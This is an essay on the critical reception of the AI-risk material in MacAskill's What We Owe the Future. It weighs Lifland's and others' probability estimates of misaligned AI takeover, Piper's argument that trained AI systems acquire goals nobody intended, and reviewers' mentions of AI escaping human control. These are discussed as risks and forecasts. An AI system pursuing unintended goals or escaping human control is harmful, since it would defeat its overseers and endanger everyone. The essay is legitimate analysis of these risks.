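For the third step, Lifland compares humanity to a child who has to hire an adult to run a company and cannot tell which candidates are honest. For the fifth step, he argues that few systems would be capable of doing a trillion dollars of damage but not of taking over, although a large accident might frighten people into acting in time.

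Lifland's estimate is the product of six guesses, so small changes to each can change it a lot. If each probability were ten percentage points lower, the result would be 16 percent. He first published 40 percent because of a multiplication error. He says he could end up anywhere between 10 and 90 percent after more thought. Carlsmith's six steps make it easier to see where people disagree, but they don't settle the disagreements. Others who used them reached very different estimates for the period to 2070. Carlsmith began at 5 percent and had moved above 10 percent by May 2022. Daniel Kokotajlo, who reviewed the report, gave 65 percent, and Soares gave more than 77 percent.

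Lifland also reports estimates from Samotsvety, a forecasting group he belongs to. Assuming no other catastrophe comes first, the group put the chance of misaligned AI takeover by 2100 at 25 percent and the chance of transformative AI by 2100 at 81 percent. It put the chance of AGI within twenty years at 32 percent. Lifland had expected much more scepticism about AI risk, because Samotsvety recruits people mostly for their forecasting records and the quality of their comments. He warns against giving general forecasters too much weight on a subject that others have studied for years. The group's figures are also not fully independent of his, since he took part in its discussions.

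### Did the book imply a one-in-three chance of transformative AI?

MacAskill never states a probability for transformative AI by 2100. Lifland infers about 33 percent by adding the 30 percent chance of faster-than-exponential growth to the 3 percent chance of takeover. He calls this too low and estimates about 80 percent himself.

Lifland's addition of 3 points to the 30 percent is doubtful. MacAskill's four paths for the world economy already total 100 percent, so takeover cannot be a fifth. If AI systems took over after a burst of growth, the 30 percent would already include that case and Lifland would be counting it twice. Adding the 3 points works only if takeover falls under one of the other paths, such as the catastrophe that kills billions. The 30 percent is also an imperfect measure of transformative AI. MacAskill says only that AI would "perhaps" drive the faster growth, so something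 else could cause it. If transformative AI arrived in 2095, it might come too late to change the century's growth.

Even so, around 30 percent is a reasonable reading, though it does not fit well with chapter 4. Cotra's best guess is a 50 percent chance of transformative AI by 2050, and Lifland points out that even the evolution anchor alone gives about 50 percent by 2100. MacAskill must have trusted her model much less than the chapter suggests.

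Lifland and MacAskill disagree about takeover partly because of timelines, but more because they differ on how dangerous advanced AI would be once it existed. If Lifland lowered his timeline probability from 0.80 to 0.33 and kept his other five probabilities, his estimate would still be 14 percent, nearly five times MacAskill's.

### The dispute over stagnation

MacAskill and Lifland disagree almost as sharply about stagnation. MacAskill considers it the most likely path for this century, at 35 percent, while Lifland puts it at 5 percent. A group of five Samotsvety forecasters that includes Lifland also estimated 5 percent, with individual answers ranging from 1 to 10 percent.

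About half of this gap comes from AI. MacAskill and Lifland both assume that transformative AI would prevent stagnation, so stagnation can happen only in worlds without it. On Lifland's reading, MacAskill gives those worlds a 67 percent probability and expects stagnation in about half of them. Lifland gives them 20 percent and expects stagnation in a quarter. He thinks that if growth were fading, at least one country would try human cloning or genetic enhancement to produce more researchers, despite the taboos.

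MacAskill and Lifland also interpret the history of research differently. MacAskill estimates that research effort has grown at least 500-fold since 1800 while productivity growth has stayed level or fallen slightly, so each unit of effort now achieves at most a five-hundredth of what it did then. Lifland accepts the figure for effort but doubts that economic statistics capture the value of software and the internet. He finds it plausible that the true rate of progress has risen 5- to 50-fold. In that case, research has become only 10 to 100 times less productive, and any slowdown should be more gradual.

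MacAskill argues that even a small chance of a very long stagnation matters. With a 90 percent chance of two centuries and a 10 percent chance of ten thousand years, the expected length is 1,180 years. Lifland's expected length is about 600 years, and he puts the chance of stagnation lasting ten thousand years or more at less than 2 percent. For it to last that long, he argues, nearly every culture would have to reject growth for millennia, without the advanced technology that might enforce such uniformity. This is a good objection, because a single dissenting country could restart progress. MacAskill's best reply is that a shrinking population or repeated catastrophes would make such a country less likely to succeed. Lifland finds repeated catastrophes the most plausible cause of a long stagnation, but he would prepare for catastrophes rather than try to speed up technology in general.

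### What MacAskill changed

In 2025 MacAskill told 80,000 Hours that his view on AI timelines had changed a lot. He now took seriously the possibility of human-level AI within three to five years, followed by an intelligence explosion, in which AI speeds up AI research and then technology as a whole. He was preparing for the possibility of at least a century's worth of technological progress in a decade.

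Part of the reason was that MacAskill had changed how he made forecasts. He had once favoured the "outside view", in which a forecaster treats the present as an ordinary time and expects broad trends to continue. A forecaster using the "inside view" looks at particular causes, such as exponential growth in the first weeks of an epidemic. MacAskill had informally compared the two since 2017, and he thought people in his own circles who used the inside view had done better on COVID-19, solar power and AI. He said he wished he had made the comparison more formally, and added that superforecasters, people with exceptional records in forecasting competitions, did not share many of his new views.

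His evidence about AI itself was stronger. Models were doing well on tests of machine learning research, the ability they would need to improve AI without human help. Computing power and algorithmic efficiency were both growing very fast. He also argued that the next five to ten years would be unusual because rising investment was taking AI from a tiny share of the economy to a large one, which can happen only once.

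MacAskill's estimate of takeover has changed much less. In an online exchange about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Soares, he put existential risk from AI at 1 to 10 percent, depending on what the term covers. That range includes the old 3 percent, but it would also include a higher figure based on his new timelines. The endnote's numbers imply roughly one takeover for every eleven cases of transformative AI. If he kept that ratio but thought transformative AI 90 percent likely this century, the chance of takeover would be about 8 percent. The range is therefore too wide to show whether he now considers AGI less dangerous or only more likely. In another comment he put total existential risk at a little below 20 percent, but that includes lasting, nearly worthless futures of every kind, so it isn't comparable with the endnote's figures.

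MacAskill still expects a slower intelligence explosion than some of his colleagues do. His best guess is that once AI fully automates AI research, the field will make as much progress in one year as it now makes in three to five. He gives a 10 to 20 percent chance to something much faster and says he could change his mind completely. The book left open whether to speed up AI. He now leans towards thinking that faster progress at present is mildly good, because it would spread the explosion over a longer period and alert society earlier. But he wants the world to be able to slow down once the explosion begins. Lifland, in his review, thought speeding up AI was bad.

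## Whether the book gave AI too little weight

Some of the sharpest criticism of the book's treatment of AI came from people who shared MacAskill's concern for the long-term future. They argued that he had his priorities wrong, because takeover by misaligned AI was a more urgent problem than improving society's values. They also complained that he had not told readers clearly what his priorities were.

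### When better values would matter

The journalist Kelsey Piper makes the fullest case about priorities in her review for the magazine *Asterisk*, also titled *What We Owe The Future*. She says she agrees with 99 percent of the longtermist worldview but doubts that the book's historical examples support it. Like Plant, she admires the abolitionists but doubts they show that anyone can influence the very distant future. The American founders shaped a future superpower, but she asks how many other people founded governments with similar hopes and failed, and how many did so in France alone at the same time.

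Lock-in would make such changes last. If people soon build superintelligent machines that steer civilisation by present-day values, any improvement in those values now could have enormous effects later. Piper concludes that without lock-in there is little longtermist case for trying to change anyone's values. She adds that the book only briefly hints at this connection, and that a newcomer would find it nearly impossible to follow.

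The case therefore depends on whether people will be able to choose AI systems' goals. MacAskill thinks they probably will but may choose badly, so it is crucial to improve values first. Piper thinks people are more likely to fail to set the goals at all. Current training methods, she writes, give AI systems goals that nobody programmed in and nobody can properly evaluate. If that is still true of far more powerful systems, their values will have little to do with ours, however wise or kind people have become, and the first task is to keep control. And a longtermist who doubts that AI will transform the world soon would probably work on other existential risks.

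Piper is right about which work helps in which future, but a higher estimate of the chance of takeover is a fairly weak reason to give up on improving values. Suppose the chance is Lifland's 35 percent instead of MacAskill's 3 percent. Leaving other catastrophes aside, the chance that people stay in control falls from 97 to 65 percent, so better values lose about a third of their expected benefit. The most that anyone could gain by preventing takeover becomes almost twelve times as large, which is a strong reason to put alignment first.

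Another reason Piper prefers to work on survival is that people can tell whether they are making progress. They can design better protective equipment or monitor wastewater for new diseases. They can also persuade others to treat animals better, but it is very hard to know whether that will improve the distant future.

Lifland objects to the order of chapter 4, which discusses people using aligned AI to entrench their values before it discusses AI takeover. He calls this a mistake of emphasis, because nobody yet knows how to align an AGI. The order is also odd given MacAskill's own argument, since people can't use an AGI to preserve their chosen values without first giving it those values.

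Lifland nevertheless praised the discussion of lock-in. He liked the section on a morally exploratory world, and said he would worry about safety researchers who only wanted AGI to adopt the values people have now. He would prefer AI to help people work out their ideal values before anyone puts them into practice. Safety researchers have long discussed a version of this idea, called coherent extrapolated volition, but Lifland thinks it is sometimes overlooked. He considers it a good reason to want altruistic people in AI research and policy.

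The writer Erik Hoel was much less sympathetic. In his *Book Review*, he accuses leaders of effective altruism of entertaining the idea that replacing humanity with AIs would be bad only if the wrong values got locked in. MacAskill's own position was milder. He wrote that he did not know how a society of morally reflective AI systems would compare with a human one. Still, it is easy to see why MacAskill's treatment of takeover seemed cold. Piper says that most longtermists are scared, and calls the absence of that fear from the book "glaring".

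### Estimates in an endnote

Lifland's first complaint about clarity is that MacAskill leaves his main estimates to endnote 2.22. The main text gives some figures for biological risks on page 113, but these are other people's estimates. MacAskill states his view of AI timelines so indirectly that Lifland missed it until someone commented on a draft of his review. Lifland thought a reader could finish the book with little preference between reducing AI risk, speeding up clean energy and maintaining technological progress.

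Lifland worried most about readers who would join effective altruism because of the book. A student might speak to a careers adviser at 80,000 Hours or visit a university group and discover that most people there considered AI the biggest longtermist priority, many of them by a large margin. He predicted that about a quarter of such newcomers would feel misled. He was happy for them to disagree about AI, but he wanted them to know what the movement believed before they joined.

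He thought *The Precipice* a much better introduction for students who might go on to work on these problems, though he preferred it only weakly for the general public. In the table of risks in Ord's book, unaligned AI has the largest estimate of any single risk. *The Precipice Revisited* (2024) repeats Ord's main estimates for the next hundred years, which are 1 in 10 for unaligned AI, 1 in 30 for pandemics, and 1 in 1,000 each for nuclear war and climate change.

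In his endnote, MacAskill also treats AI as the largest of these risks, though he and Ord differ about their size. *The Precipice* shows the ranking in a table, while readers of *What We Owe the Future* have to work it out from the notes.

One commenter on Lifland's review thought people relied too heavily on Ord's total of one in six, given how speculative it was. Lifland agreed that this was a drawback of prominent numbers, but he still wanted authors to publish them and say how easily they might change. MacAskill's later change of mind partly supports the commenter, because a timeline printed in the main text in 2022 would have been badly out of date by 2025. But MacAskill could have ranked the risks without giving numbers. He told forum readers that he thought the large majority of existential risk came from AI, and he could have said the same in the book.

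The blogger Scott Alexander had a related complaint. In his *Book Review* on the blog *Astral Codex Ten*, he observes that a few court cases in the 1600s might have kept slavery from taking hold in America, whereas ending it later took a civil war. He wanted to know which of today's problems are still at the court-case stage. MacAskill says little about this, according to Alexander, "besides gesturing about something something AI". (Alexander's own suggestion was to oppose octopus farming before the industry is big enough to fight back.)

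The joke is unfair to chapter 4, which describes several ways AGI could preserve values. Still, Alexander and Piper both knew the subject well before reading the book, and both thought it connected moral change to AI poorly. Readers new to the subject probably found the connection harder to see.

### Whether AI risk needs longtermism

In April 2022, before the book came out, Alexander argued in *"Long-Termism" vs. "Existential Risk"* that people who want the public to care about AI should start with the danger to the public. Cotra's report gave a 10 percent chance of transformative AI by 2031. Alexander's deliberately inflammatory summary was that unaligned AI might kill anyone under about fifty, along with everyone they know. People can take this danger seriously without any opinion about the moral importance of people in the year 30,000.

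To support this, he calculated that reducing the risk of extinction by one in a million would save, on average, about 7,000 of the people now alive. Charities like those the evaluator GiveWell recommends would need about $30 million to save that many. A project that achieved the same reduction for less would therefore be better value, even ignoring future generations.

The journalist Matthew Yglesias made a similar argument, which the newsletter *Future Matters* summarised alongside a reply by Lifland. Lifland roughly estimated that work on AI risk does about as much good per dollar for beings alive today as work on animal welfare, so someone who cared only about the present might reasonably give to animal charities. Alexander answered that many people do not care much about animals, and that for them AI would still be the better cause. He also pointed out that MacAskill had to side with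 Lifland, since there would be little reason to write a book promoting longtermism if it never changed anyone's priorities.

Alexander's pitch works well for an AI takeover but hardly at all for value lock-in. A takeover that killed everyone would be a disaster for people alive today, whereas a lock-in of mediocre values might leave them quite comfortable and do nearly all its harm to later generations. Since MacAskill was more worried about lock-in, he had a reason other than publicity to start with longtermism.

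### MacAskill's defence

MacAskill made much the same point when he replied under Alexander's post. He feared that a movement built around survival would neglect the possibility that people solve alignment and then use AI to lock in poor values. He thought a large share of the future's expected value would be lost this way. He also worried that people who learned how powerful AI could be but did not care about the long term might try to speed it up, because they thought the chance of living forever was worth a small risk of misalignment. And if AI progress slowed for a decade, people who had joined out of fear might move on to other things. Progress did not slow, but his general point that it is safer to promote goals than means still stands. People who give up beef for their health, for example, may eat more chicken.

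MacAskill gave a different explanation for the lack of ranked priorities in the forum question session of August 2022. He said chapters 2 to 7 were for someone who thinks it is crazy to suppose that anyone can improve the long-term future. Someone who accepts that it is possible and asks what to do first would need "another few books", including one just on the size of the risk from AI. Those books would also be less timeless, because priorities might change within a few years. He admitted that the lack of ranking made the book less helpful to effective altruists, and attributed it to limits of time and space. He said that if he had been writing for them, he would have included a lot more on AI and many more numbers, and would have been more willing to speculate.

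This explains why MacAskill did not defend a ranking at length, but not why he didn't state one, which would have taken only a paragraph.

He also had tactical reasons. Message tests by the research organisation Rethink Priorities suggested to him that the educated public liked longtermism and existential risk about equally well. He said AI risk "doesn't do great", but that result came from a question about how much the government should prepare for each of about ten threats, not from a test of a message about AI risk. AI came last, which MacAskill conceded did not tell them very much. He had also seen people on Twitter dismiss AI risk as a tech-bro issue or a doomsday cult, although AI takeover takes up only a small part of the book.

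The tests don't clearly favour longtermism either. Alexander could have used two of the three messages that did best. One warned of pandemics and other threats to humanity's long-term future, and the other said that people's children or grandchildren might well face a catastrophe.

MacAskill's caution was understandable when he wrote the book, but it was out of date within months. Ord notes that ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, three months after the book, and that a year later 28 countries and the European Union signed a declaration at a summit explicitly focused on existential risk from AI.

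### A gentler introduction

Some commenters on Lifland's review defended MacAskill's approach. One asked whether the two books could complement each other, for different audiences or at different stages. Another argued that public support might matter a great deal when transformative AI arrives, especially for decisions about whose values it should serve. This commenter thought the book could make politicians more receptive to good proposals later, and that a book mainly about AI would have been easier to dismiss. In a comment on Alexander's post, a psychology professor wrote that constant talk of extinction leads to burnout and fatalism, and that a hopeful message might reach people who are put off by alarm, including religious believers who already think about eternity.

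Lifland doubted that more than about a quarter of the public had the time and philosophical inclination for longtermism. He put the chance of a cultural shift large enough to matter at less than 5 percent if AI was less than forty years away. He would rather have directed the effort at machine learning researchers, or at a very good book about alignment for journalists and intellectuals. He also expected it to backfire if the movement won people over with longtermism while caring mostly about AI, because a journalist would eventually notice.

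Other readers agreed with him about candour. One wrote that if leading longtermists' view of the future depends on digital minds, they should say so in public, however off-putting it sounds. A commenter under Alexander's post doubted that longtermism was a useful first step, arguing that people still have to be persuaded that AI is dangerous, and once they are, they hardly need longtermism to want to act.

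Lifland's path into the movement supports both sides. He read MacAskill's earlier book, *Doing Good Better*, for a college class in 2018 and loved it. At his first effective altruism conference the next year, he was surprised by how much people talked about AI, and it took him about three more years to be convinced they were right. He thinks he would have been convinced sooner if someone had given him the arguments directly at the start. But the gentle introduction worked on him, and people it drove away are unlikely to be commenting on the forum.

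### Reviewers outside the movement

Few general reviewers thought the book had too little AI in it. The philosopher Peter Wolfendale, in *The Weight of Forever*, reads MacAskill as ranking AGI above engineered pandemics, war and climate change, and objects that the ranking rests on experts' guesses rather than arguments about what would cause AGI. In practice, he says, this reasoning never lets a probability fall to zero, so however good the case against sudden godlike AGI, longtermists can multiply the small remaining probability by astronomical stakes and rank it above far more tangible dangers.

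That objection would be serious against someone who relied on a one-in-a-billion chance, but MacAskill put the chance of takeover at 3 percent, which would be worth worrying about on almost any view. Wolfendale's distrust of expert surveys is better founded, because the answers in the one MacAskill cites were so inconsistent. Wolfendale does not mind the book's more futuristic material, but he reports that most of the book's critics were very sceptical of that material.

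Alexander Zaitchik was one of the most hostile critics. In *The Heavy Price of Longtermism*, for the *New Republic*, he portrays AI as the purpose of the whole project. In his account, growth must continue until hyperintelligent machines can carry it to the stars, even as mines and oil wells ruin the Earth. He cites a geologist's estimate that giving up fossil fuels while continuing to grow would take 940 million tons of nickel, or 400 years of mining at the present rate. Physical limits to growth are a fair challenge to chapter 7. But MacAskill advises acting on climate change now and building up a research field on AGI safety, so he is not asking readers to drop the climate for AI.

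The political scientist Rob Reich and his coauthor Lorenzo Manuali are more appreciative. In *The Long, Long, Long Run*, they credit the book with drawing attention to lock-in and AI safety, but deny that anyone needs longtermism to care about either. Plant agrees, and notes that GPT-4, released after the book, had already made AGI seem "a very present concern".

Reich and Manuali also accused MacAskill of hiding strong longtermism behind a commonsense version, because strong longtermism implies that a talented young person should work on AI rather than global poverty. In his reply to Alexander, MacAskill said he argued for the weaker version because he was more confident of it and because, for now, both versions mostly support the same actions. Like Lifland, Reich and Manuali thought the book made the movement look milder than it was. Lifland wanted more openness so that the right people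 would join, while Reich and Manuali wanted readers to see what they were being asked to accept.

In the friendliest review, *The philosophical necessity of long-term thinking* (2022), *Prospect*'s reviewer wrote that it was a matter of taste whether MacAskill's thinking about AI was "bonkers or inspired", but leaned towards inspired.

These reviewers saw that MacAskill thought AI was important, which is some evidence against Lifland's fear that readers would miss it, though reviewers read more carefully than most people. But they tended to miss the particular danger he had in mind. Zaitchik lists "unleashed AI" as a high extinction risk, although MacAskill deliberately kept it out of his chapter on extinction. The *Prospect* review discusses AI that escapes human control, and Reich and Manuali discuss machines that subjugate humanity. None of the three reviews says much about people using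 obedient AI to entrench their own values, which was MacAskill's greatest worry in chapter 4.

### MacAskill's work since 2025

MacAskill now expects AGI much sooner than he did in 2022, and he focuses on what he calls AGI preparedness, which means getting ready for misalignment and for other problems, such as people using AI to seize power. He now mostly agrees with his critics about how prominent AI should be.

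MacAskill has changed his view of AI takeover much less. *Better Futures* is about improving the futures in which civilisation survives, and in *Persistent Path-Dependence* he expects most of this century's influence on the long term to come from something other than extinction or AI takeover. Piper's disagreement with him therefore remains unresolved.

Lifland's numbers give some support to MacAskill's emphasis. Although Lifland leaned towards Ord's view of how good the future would be, he guessed that humanity had only about a 15 percent chance of reaching the best possible future if it avoided catastrophe. If that future is worth 100 and, for simplicity, every other future is worth 0, a 35 percent chance of AI takeover makes the expected value of the future 0.65 × 15, or about 10. Eliminating the risk of takeover would raise it to 15, while ensuring that every surviving civilisation reached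 the best future would raise it to 65, even with the risk of takeover unchanged. So even if takeover is quite likely, there could be far more to gain from improving the futures in which civilisation survives than from preventing takeover, provided that anyone knows how to improve them.

Piper doubted that anyone did. MacAskill's recent interest in the character of AI systems is a partial answer, because it is more concrete than trying to change the values of whole societies and hoping that machines will one day inherit them. AI developers already decide how their systems should behave, and outsiders can try to influence those decisions. But most of the benefit of this work depends on developers being able to reliably give their systems the character they intend, and Piper's main objection was that they probably can't.
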